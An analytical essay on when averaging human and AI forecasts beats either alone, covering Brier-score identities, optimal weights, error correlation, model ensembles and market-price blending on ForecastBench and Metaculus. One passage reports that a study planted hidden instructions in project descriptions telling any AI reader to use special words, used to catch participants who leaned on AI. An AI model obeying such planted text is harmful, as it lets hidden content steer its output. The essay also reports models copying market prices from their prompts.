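Suppose a person gives an event a 60% chance, an AI forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The person scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.04, so the mean of their scores is 0.10. The average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.01 better than that mean. This improvement equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts (0.20² / 4 = 0.01).

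The same relationship holds on every question. If *x* is the person's error (the probability minus the outcome) and *y* is the AI's, the average forecast has an error of (*x* + *y*)/2, and

((*x* + *y*)/2)² = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

The outcome cancels out of *x* − *y*, which leaves only the difference between the two probabilities. Taking the mean over all questions gives

Brier score of the average = mean of the two Brier scores − ¼ × mean squared disagreement

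This is the two-forecaster case of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to explain why some groups of AI models forecast better than others.

A 50-50 average never scores worse than the mean of the two forecasters' scores, but beating the better forecaster is harder. The average can't do so on a single yes-or-no question, because it lies between the two forecasts and the outcome is either 0 or 1. It can beat the better forecaster only over several questions, if the person is closer on some and the AI on others. Suppose two events both happen, and the person says 90% and 50% while the AI says 50% and 90%. Each scores 0.13, but their average is 70% both times and scores a better 0.09.

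The mean of two scores lies halfway between them, so averaging has to make up half the gap to match the better forecaster. A quarter of the mean squared disagreement must therefore exceed half the gap, which means that

mean squared disagreement > 2 × (worse score − better score)

Suppose the person scores 0.1225 and the AI 0.09. The gap is 0.0325, so the average beats the AI only if the mean squared disagreement exceeds twice that, or 0.065. Taking the square root, the two must typically disagree by more than about 25 percentage points. If they typically differ by only 10 points, the average scores 0.104, which is worse than the AI alone. If the scores are 0.100 and 0.095, however, a typical disagreement of just over 10 points is enough.

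Averaging is thus easiest to justify when the two forecasters are about equally accurate. If the AI in the second example improved from 0.095 to 0.07 while the person stayed at 0.100, the disagreement needed for the average to beat the AI would rise from 10 points to about 24. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, the best model was so far ahead of the best human that combining the two gave a less accurate ranking than the model alone.

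Disagreement also has to come from useful differences between the forecasts, because random noise makes their average worse. Adding noise of about 10 percentage points to the AI's forecasts would increase the mean squared disagreement by 0.01, but it would also worsen the AI's score by 0.01 and the average's score by 0.0025.

### Unequal weights

An average can also give the better forecaster more weight. If the weaker forecaster gets a weight of *w* and *D* is the mean squared disagreement, the combined score is

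(1 − *w*) × better score + *w* × worse score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

The weight that makes this as low as possible is

*w* = ½ − (worse score − better score)/(2*D*)

If the person scores 0.1225, the AI scores 0.09, and their forecasts typically differ by 25 points, an equal average scores 0.0906, slightly worse than the AI alone. The formula gives the person a weight of 24%, which lowers the score to 0.0864. Including a weaker forecaster can therefore help even when a simple average would score worse than the better forecaster alone.

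The best combination gives the worse forecaster some weight whenever the mean squared disagreement between the two forecasters exceeds the gap in their scores. An equal-weight average beats the better forecaster only when the mean squared disagreement is more than twice that gap. The table gives the typical disagreement, in percentage points, needed to beat the better forecaster.

| Worse score | Better score | With equal weights | With the best weights |
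|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.095 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.1225 | 0.09 | 25 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 40 | 28 |

Below the figure in the last column, the best weight for the weaker forecaster is negative, so the combined forecast should move away from that forecaster's estimate. For example, if the human is the weaker forecaster and has a weight of −10%, an AI forecast of 60% and a human forecast of 70% would combine to 59%.

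Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive an equivalent formula and distinguish whether a model should replace an existing forecast from whether it can improve one. Accuracy rankings tend to merge these two questions. In the paper's backtest, the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, but adding the four models improved those forecasts by 3.35%.

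In practice, the weights are estimates from past questions, and a small sample can make them misleading. Tiwari and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing weights fitted to one source, such as a particular market, with weights fitted to all sources. The two sets count equally when the source has 50 resolved questions, and the source's own weights count for more above that number.

Leakage can distort the weights too. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. The leading commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than smaller ones, but the difference fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. Weights learned from the older questions could therefore be too high for models that had seen the answers in training. Even so, when Douven learned weights from 160 older questions and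 applied them to 94 later ones, the combined forecast beat every individual model and every simple average.

### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

The formula for the best weight requires both forecasters' scores, but someone using a new model on a new kind of question doesn't know the AI's score. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when that person can still be sure of benefiting from the AI.

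In Byun and Wilder's basic model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from two signals: their own judgment, *H*, and the AI's output, *A*. Each signal is a multiple of the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. Byun and Wilder scale *H* so that it is the person's best forecast without the AI. With the AI, the person can forecast *H* + *bA*, where *b* is a fixed number. Accuracy is measured by mean squared error, as in the Brier score.

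The person knows how accurate their own judgment is. They also know how closely their signal and the AI's move together, because they can easily ask the AI about hundreds of cases. They don't know how closely the AI's signal follows the truth, because that requires outcomes, which may take years or an expensive experiment to obtain. Byun and Wilder represent this with an uncertainty set, a collection of possible situations that differ only in the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth (how strongly the two rise and fall together). The person needs one value of *b* that reduces their expected error in every situation in the set.

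If the person knew the true covariance, they could benefit from any information in the AI's signal that their own lacked. When they are uncertain about it, they can still be sure of a gain if the AI's signal has at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with their own.

An AI's signal helps if it tends to be high when the person's forecast is too low. The signal has two parts, the truth and the AI's error. The truth part helps because an imperfect forecaster tends to estimate too low when the true value is high. The error part also helps if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, since the AI then tends to err upwards when the person errs downwards. If the errors are positively correlated, the error part pushes the person further in the direction of their mistake.

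Positively correlated errors don't rule out a guaranteed gain, but they make it conditional. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest possible covariance between the two errors. Let *N* be the share of the variance in the person's signal that is noise. A positive *b* that always helps exists if and only if

γ < δ × *N*

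The largest improvement the person can guarantee is (δ*N* − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's signal.

Suppose the truth and the AI's signal each have a variance of 1, δ is 0.5, and 40% of the variance in the person's signal is noise. The covariance of the errors must then stay below 0.20. If it is at most 0.10, the person can guarantee a reduction in mean squared error from 0.40 to 0.39. A more skilled person, with only 10% noise, would need the covariance to stay below 0.05, so the same AI would offer them no guarantee. When errors are positively correlated, the case for using the AI depends largely on the person being a poor forecaster. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation.

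Their guarantee covers only augmentation, so the AI alone could still be more accurate. A person who can't guarantee a gain may still get one, because the condition has to hold even in the worst situation in the set.

### Do people and AI make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors on two datasets. The first paired 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions with forecasts from GPT-5. The second paired human forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with forecasts from the smaller GPT-5-mini. They then changed the prompt to try to make the models' errors less like people's.

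| Instruction to the model | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Take a contrarian position | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human explanation | 0.985 | not tested |
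| Ignore the background and resolution criteria | 0.967 | not tested |

Only the contrarian prompt changed the correlation much. It told the model to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On ForecastBench, the other four alternatives slightly raised the correlation. The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset that Byun and Wilder tried.

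GPT-5-mini forecast the survey experiments less accurately with the contrarian prompt than with any other, but combining those forecasts with the human forecasts reduced the recalibrated human error by 6.5%. Its ordinary forecasts were more accurate but reduced the error by only 2.7%. This case fits the theory, though with 43 experiments the difference could be due to chance.

The ForecastBench correlations are much less reliable. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. ForecastBench's superforecasters scored 0.111 in another analysis. The contrarian prompt also cut GPT-5's error to 0.216, which would be strange if its ordinary forecasts leaned toward the correct answers. An error in matching forecasts to outcomes could explain all of this, but Byun and Wilder do not discuss it.

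Correlations between errors are also hard to interpret on any set of yes-or-no questions, because the outcome pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Any forecast below 100% is too low if the event happens, and any forecast above 0% is too high if it doesn't. If two people answer coin-flip questions with independent random probabilities between 40% and 60%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.99. Averaging their forecasts helps little because most of their error comes from the coin, not because they misjudged the questions in the same way. Byun and Wilder's condition concerns whether forecasts vary together among cases with the same true value, and in the coin-flip example they don't. The survey experiments are better evidence here because their outcomes are effect sizes rather than yes or no.

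Even a well-measured relationship between human and AI forecasts may not hold for a new topic. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for combining the forecasts on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining one. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the error was about six times as large as with weights fitted to that topic. For ForecastBench questions about closing prices, weights from the other topics did better than weights fitted to those questions.

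### Teams of AI models

The averaging identity also applies to two AI models. Repeated runs of the same model produce similar forecasts, so averaging in another run adds little. Adding a less accurate model may help more if its errors partly offset the first model's.

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic backtested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They ran five models in the same scaffold: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They then tried all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts with at most three from any one model.

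The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the best score by about 0.6 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two models' forecasts were so similar that either could mostly replace the other.

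Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and regard the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures. They also used the same questions to pick the best team and to measure its score, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, of whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one outside the team. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, and the members of each group had more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's best model.

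With weights learned from half of the questions, only 28.1% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model on the other half. With a simple average, only 6.2% did. Larger teams were not reliably better either. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and fell back to 11 with four or five.

Peng and colleagues looked for successful pairs after the results were known, whereas a user would have to choose a pair in advance. Many groups had dozens of pairs, so some would have succeeded by luck. The learned weights also didn't have to add up to one, so they could correct forecasts that tended to be too high or too low. A control experiment suggested that this correction could not generally explain the gains.

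### Different models, shared mistakes

Using models from several companies does not guarantee independent forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro suggests that overlapping internet training text, or similar training methods and designs, may explain these correlations, but did not test either explanation.

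If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 1.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same ceiling for AI systems that judge other systems' answers. These figures probably exaggerate how alike Spiro's models were, because the shared outcome raises the correlation, as it does with coin flips.

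All three models overestimated how often the answer would be Yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared mistakes. The average of their forecasts would still be 11 points too high, though recalibration could correct this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the shared-outcome problem by using questions with several possible wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. These were general tests, not forecasting questions, but the results suggest that choosing the most accurate models may produce a team whose members make similar mistakes.

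Something similar may happen between AI and people. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and others that found more accurate AI forecasts were also more closely correlated with human crowd forecasts. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two good forecasters should both give high probabilities to events that are likely to happen. But if the AI becomes more accurate and disagrees less with the crowd, both changes make it harder for an average of the two to beat the AI alone.

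Models with different designs can also read the same news. If three bots find a false report that two governments have signed a ceasefire, all three may raise their forecasts, but their agreement adds no evidence that the report is true. The survey by Xu and colleagues therefore recommends that tests of AI teams report how much their evidence overlaps as well as which models they use. It also describes research in which giving AI agents different evidence discouraged copying and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

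A forecaster can also lose independence by seeing another forecast first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the existing market, crowd or statistical forecast before asking for their own, the potential gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 Brier points. If people react in the same way, anyone who plans to average their forecast with an AI's should write down their own before seeing the AI's.

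## Do people still add accuracy to a strong AI forecaster?

A prediction-market price, which combines many people's judgments, has improved the AI's forecasts in most tests so far. There is much less evidence that one person can improve on a strong AI system. Nobody seems to have published the most obvious test, which is to average the forecasts of the best 2026 bots with those of the best human forecasters.

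### Earlier hybrids

Companies have long had managers adjust sales forecasts that a program extrapolates from a product's past sales. In 2009, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues reported on more than 60,000 such forecasts from four supply-chain companies. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

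*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), by Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, describes SAGE, a system that applied the same idea to world events. They built it for a competition organized by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Over eight months, 1,085 users forecast 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi in November 2019. For 177 of the questions, the system could chart past data and extrapolate from them with a statistical model. It also had specialized models for subjects such as elections, but these either covered very few questions or performed poorly.

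Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned 547 participants to three groups. The first saw past data, the second also saw a statistical forecast, and the third could adjust the model behind that forecast. Skilled forecasters with access to machine forecasts did better than those who saw only the data. The full system, which also averaged machine forecasts into the crowd's, beat a human-only baseline. This augmentation depended on a natural division of labor, in which the models extrapolated data series and people handled most of the rest.

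Language models ended that division because they can attempt any question. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues blended their AI forecaster with a human crowd, giving the AI only 20% of the weight. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reports that such a blend can beat both the AI and the crowd.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and had them revise their own. The revised forecasts were 17% to 28% more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The models apparently adjusted towards the human median less well than a fixed rule would have.

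### Adding a market price to an AI forecast

The AIA Forecaster was the subject of one of the best-documented tests of a strong AI system alongside human forecasts. It averages ten draft forecasts from OpenAI's o3 model, and uses its supervising model's forecast instead only if the supervisor's confidence rating for the change is high. It recalibrates forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by the square root of 3, which turns 70% into about 81%.

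On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), compared with 0.118 for a single draft forecast and 0.114 for the mean of ten drafts. Superforecasters scored 0.111, which was not significantly different from the system's score (p = 0.15). The researchers also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI stayed slightly ahead even with the correction that favored the superforecasters most. With scores this close, an equal average of the AI and superforecaster forecasts would beat both if the two typically disagreed by more than about 8 percentage points. The researchers focused instead on combining their system with market prices.

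For that test they collected 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, leaving out short-lived and thinly traded ones. They asked for a forecast of each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. They then calculated the weights for the AI's forecast and the market price that gave the lowest Brier score, and tested the blend on questions left out of the calculation.

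Tao and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. In September 2026 they chose 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within 14 days, leaving out any with a price below 10% or above 90%. They saved search results every two days while the questions were open. After the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to four models released before the questions opened, so neither the searches nor the training data could leak an answer. They hid the market price from the models and later blended it with the models' mean forecast. The table shows the scores for forecasts made from the last search results saved for each of the 144 questions that had resolved.

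| Test | Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Blend | AI's weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench markets | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |
| ForecastGym, equal weights | 144 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 50% |
| ForecastGym, Halawi's weights | 144 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 20% |

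On the heavily traded markets, adding the market price improved the AI's score by 16%, while adding the AI's forecast improved the market's score by only 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%, which suggests that the AI did add some accuracy. But each market appears five times among the 1,610 questions, so they provide much less information than 1,610 independent questions would.

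The averaging formula explains why blending the AI's forecasts with market prices beat the market price here but not in ForecastGym. With the best weights, the AIA Forecaster's forecasts had to differ from prices in the heavily traded markets by more than about 12 percentage points for a blend to beat the market, and the scores imply that they typically differed by about 21. In ForecastGym the AI was much further behind the market, so the forecasts had to differ from market prices by more than about 21 points, but they typically differed by only 18 or 19. No blend that gave the AI positive weight would therefore have beaten the market price, though the published scores are rounded and the ForecastGym paper gives no confidence intervals for its blends. The 0.003 gap between the market and the better blend could easily be due to chance.

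Some of this difference probably comes from the AI systems themselves. The AIA Forecaster directs its own searches, averages ten forecasts and recalibrates the result. The ForecastGym models each read a fixed set of search results and gave one forecast. These models are newer but ran in a simpler scaffold, so the test may understate what a specialized 2026 bot could add to a market.

Leakage may also have made the AI look more accurate than it was in the backtest. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. Their automatic detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 search records. But when they replaced the forecast on every heavily flagged ForecastBench question with 50%, the overall score worsened by less than 1%.

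The choice of model can make leakage much worse. When the researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of o3, it scored 0.108 on the heavily traded markets, which would have beaten the market price. But they found that 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. Taken at face value, the score would have suggested that the traders had little to add.

On the ForecastBench markets, the AI alone was more accurate than the market or the blend, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing. The evidence for this is weak. With only 76 questions, the confidence interval for the market's weight runs from zero to 58%. The AI's score of 0.075 also matches that of the version that had the price in its prompt. If this was the same version, it had already used the traders' information.

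They also ran a small live test in August 2025, which rules out leakage. On the 64 markets that closed within the test period, the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few questions, and the researchers did not report a score for a blend of the two. All 64 markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so the test covers only the very near future.

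Tao and colleagues also showed the market price to one of their models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and let it trade. The model moved its forecast about halfway to the market price, much as an equal average of the two would. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, and its trades made no significant profit.

How much an AI can add also depends on how many people are already forecasting. Tiwari and colleagues found that their language models made larger corrections to thinly traded markets and small crowds than to busy markets and large crowds. They suggest that a bigger crowd may already have most of the information a model could supply, but note that the number of participants does not directly measure accuracy. Their four models could not search for news, so the pattern might differ for current bots.

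### One expert and the best model

A market price reflects many people who choose the questions they know about and risk money on their answers, whereas a single expert has to answer whatever comes up. The venture tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested what one expert could add to the best AI model.

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the language models' training cutoffs. Twenty models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned each model's 870 answers into a ranking. They also asked 346 managers to make three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects. Everyone received the same project descriptions.

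The main measure was the correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking by money raised, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average for random guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor reached 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.67.

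Equal weighting only partly explains why the mix did not beat Gemini alone. The three figures imply a correlation of about 0.58 between Gemini's ranking and the investor's. An equal mix would have beaten Gemini alone only if that correlation had been below about 0.29. Even with the best possible weights, adding the investor's ranking would have raised Gemini's 0.74 by less than 0.01, because most of what the investor got right was already in Gemini's ranking.

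With only 30 projects, though, chance could account for a drop of 0.07, and even the large gap between Gemini and the best investor was only borderline significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also picked out the best model and the best investor after seeing the results. When they repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' ranking was only moderately similar to the first one. Someone who had to choose a model in advance might have picked a worse one, and an expert might then have had more to add.

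The managers did much better on a different measure. The top five projects in their ranking raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Several language models had similar or better results. An investor who wants to find a few big successes may therefore find the managers' ranking more useful than its overall correlation suggests. But one project raised $481,926 out of a total of about $1.3 million, so this measure depends heavily on a few projects.

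The design also made everyone rely on the same written summary, which removed one of the main advantages people can have. A manager or investor could not call a supplier, try the product or use private knowledge of the market. People may add more accuracy when they know something the AI cannot find.

All of these tests combined forecasts that people and AI had made separately. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* notes that its results do not rule out gains from people and AI working together on a forecast. An expert who reads a bot's reasoning might notice that the bot has misunderstood the question and correct only that forecast, whereas a fixed average changes all of them. The live assistance experiments let people and AI work together, but mostly with older models and people who were not expert forecasters.

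### When the human score already includes AI

Robert de Neufville says in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that top forecasters use AI for research. If Metaculus' Pros do too, their near-tie with the bots in 2026 was partly a tie between AI-assisted people and AI alone. There appear to be no published figures on how often Pros or superforecasters use AI, or how much it changes their scores.

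The 2023 assistant experiment tested members of the public, so it doesn't show how an AI assistant would affect a Pro forecaster's accuracy. The effect could be smaller for a Pro, or even negative if the AI's advice is worse than the Pro's own judgment.

The age of a human baseline roughly indicates how much AI influenced it. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, when language models were much weaker, so AI probably affected those forecasts less than it affects a Pro's today. The venture tournament had much stricter controls. The investors worked from paper on a recorded video call, without AI or search engines. The researchers excluded managers who pasted text, typed implausibly fast or used special words that hidden instructions in the descriptions told AI to use. The tournament's human scores are therefore closer to the accuracy of people alone.

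Some bots also use human forecasts. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots from tournaments in Fall 2025 and Spring 2026. Five had used the human community's forecast on the tournament platform as a starting point until the platform stopped making it available. Four described using prices for similar questions on markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. One builder said this was hard to do well because the market's question and resolution criteria often differed slightly from the tournament's.

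Bots can affect the human crowd in turn. Another builder said that AI-generated forecasts had influenced the community forecast so much that it was no longer a reliable test. Prediction markets have the same problem, since anyone who trades on a bot's advice helps set the "human" price.

This mixing reduces disagreement between the Pros' and bots' forecasts, so averaging them may add little accuracy even if people and AI each contributed a lot.

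The gain from averaging the Pros with the bots might be small. If the two teams were equally accurate and typically disagreed by 10 percentage points, the average would improve on either team's Brier score by 0.0025. Confirming that improvement would take roughly 700 independent questions, or about seven seasons of Metaculus' contest at 100 shared questions each. But Metaculus already has both teams' forecasts, so it could average them for past seasons, which could at least show how much the teams disagree.

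### People as builders of bots

A forecaster who no longer improves a bot's individual forecasts may still improve the bot, because people decide how its scaffold works.

Dhawka and colleagues describe a question that depended on how many cities a website would show on a map. A forecasting bot took an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It found that the page's last edit was in 2022, looked up the author, and worked out that he had since changed jobs. It concluded that an update was unlikely and gave 29 cities a 90% probability. The builder, whose bot was one of the best in the sample, was pleased with the result and added the example to the bot's instructions to encourage similar research.

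Much of the other work is debugging. One bot was almost certain that Google's stock would rise above a particular price because it had already done so, though the question was about the future. Another read "May 25" as a date in an earlier year and treated an upcoming event as past. A human forecaster would rarely make either mistake, and a builder who notices one can stop the bot from repeating it.

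Some errors are harder to find. One builder's program sometimes overwrote part of the bot's instructions with the wrong text. The model still returned a plausible probability, so nothing looked broken, but the forecast was probably much worse. When the same builder changed the instructions for combining several draft forecasts, the model began making a new forecast instead, without access to the research, and the result was much worse than the drafts.

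The builders' own forecasting experience had mixed value. Many tried to teach their bots methods human forecasters use, such as starting from base rates and combining independent opinions. One former professional forecaster built a bot that made 54 predictions for each question, based on low, middle and high scenarios, but it was among the less competitive bots in the sample. The builder of a top-five bot said "complexity is unintuitively bad" and that the model usually did better with less interference. Two of the four builders whose bots finished in the top ten had no forecasting experience.

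Builders also struggle to tell whether a change to their bots has helped. One said that a useful backtest needs at least 30 to 50 questions and perhaps more than 100. At about $1 per question, each 100-question test costs about $100, while even a successful bot may win only a few thousand dollars. Most builders read the bot's output instead. One team spent about half of its development time reading logs, and another builder's bot produced 10 megabytes of logs per forecast.

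Builders spend much less time on a bot once it is running, between ten minutes a day and a couple of hours a month. One builder mainly reads the forecasts that differ sharply from the human community's and judges whether the bot's reasoning is very good or very bad. Human forecasts can therefore help builders find errors even if they are no more accurate than the bot's on average.

These interviews show what builders do, but not how much accuracy each kind of work adds. All the builders had won prizes, so the researchers can't compare the winners' methods with those of people who failed. Benjamin Wilson, one of the researchers, also works at Metaculus.

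### How much supervision is still needed?

Forecasters disagree about how long people will remain useful, and many of them have a financial interest in the answer. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, says that language models have not matched its forecasters. Adding its teams' forecasts to a language model's should improve accuracy if the teams have information or insights that the model lacks, but Good Judgment has not published a test of this.

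De Neufville used to think that AI forecasters were far from human performance, partly because they lack the feel for events that people get from experience, but he changed his mind during the past year. In Telling the Future he now argues that people often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

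De Neufville thinks the remaining question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. He notes that they sometimes misapply probability, rely too much on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. People make these mistakes too, so a human supervisor might not catch them. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and would benefit if customers believed that AI forecasters needed little supervision.

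Others expect the human contribution to disappear, including Schoenegger and colleagues, who compared forecasting with chess. Some bot builders are already moving in this direction. One told Dhawka and colleagues that comparing a bot with the human community's forecast could be "limiting" for anyone who expects the bot to outperform it.

The chess comparison is imperfect because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a forecasting bot can miss public information and lacks most private information. A trader who works in an industry may know something that no search would find, and the market price can include that knowledge even if most other traders are worse forecasters than the bot. Alur and colleagues, whose employer Bridgewater makes money from forecasts, also caution that their results do not remove the need for human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

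## How much does an AI forecast depend on its data sources?

An AI forecaster gets its information from its training data, its prompt and its searches. If the prompt includes a prediction-market price, the forecast can be accurate even if the AI adds little to the human traders' estimate. That accuracy may disappear on questions that have no market.

### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench provides the most evidence on how much AI forecasts depend on their data sources, because it gives systems on its tournament leaderboard a price for each market question. It records the price when it selects the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. Language models on its baseline leaderboard work without the price, search or other tools.

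The benchmark's operators also run some of their own models on the same questions with and without the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 30 of these pairs and found that the price improved the score in 29. The median gain was 15.66 points on the Brier Index, the benchmark's 100-point scale. The models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than the 50 they would get by answering 50% to every question.

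Alur and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a backtest on 76 early ForecastBench market questions. Giving a model without search the market price improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103, or about 2 points on the Brier Index. The model's training data ended less than two months before the date of the questions, which may be why the price helped less.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several models were copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. At the time it was the top language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Copying also hid progress. Among models that weren't given the price, the best Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, compared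 with 0.015 on the leaderboard where models received it.

The original scoring rules of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) encouraged models to copy the crowd forecast. Until a market question resolved, a forecast's provisional score depended on how close it was to the previous day's crowd forecast. A model that stayed near the market price would usually get a good provisional score, even if the price later turned out to be wrong.

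### The copier baseline

Dominus proposes comparing every entry with an imaginary forecaster who submits the price from the prompt and does nothing else. The Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced, makes this easy to calculate:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In August 2026, market prices on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769. The prices in the prompts were ten days older and scored worse, at 0.0845. A forecaster that copies the prompt prices therefore scores 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9. The table compares this with other scores on market questions.

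| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better if they had copied the market price instead of using it as one piece of evidence. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a forecaster that only copies the price.

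Dominus also tested whether chance could explain each entry's result. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given in the prompt, but the test used the price on the due date. A system could match that later price only by looking it up, so the test is harsher than a comparison with the price in the prompt.

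The finding that no entry beat the market is weaker than it appears, because the test could not have detected a single excellent system. Dominus estimated the role of chance by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005. With 527 tests, the correction would have counted an entry as significant only if at least six entries had reached that minimum.

Two forecasters came close. Without the correction, Cassi's system beat the market with p = 0.004 and the superforecasters with p = 0.017. Dominus considers these uncorrected figures fair because other people had already named both as the leading contenders. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline since 2024. But Cassi's system drew attention because it was already leading on many of the same questions, so its p-value probably exaggerates the evidence.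 The system scored 4.3 points higher than someone who copied the price on the due date, so fresher prices alone do not explain its lead.

The superforecasters also had the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 market questions that have resolved, they had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. This suggests that they added information to the price, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast without it.

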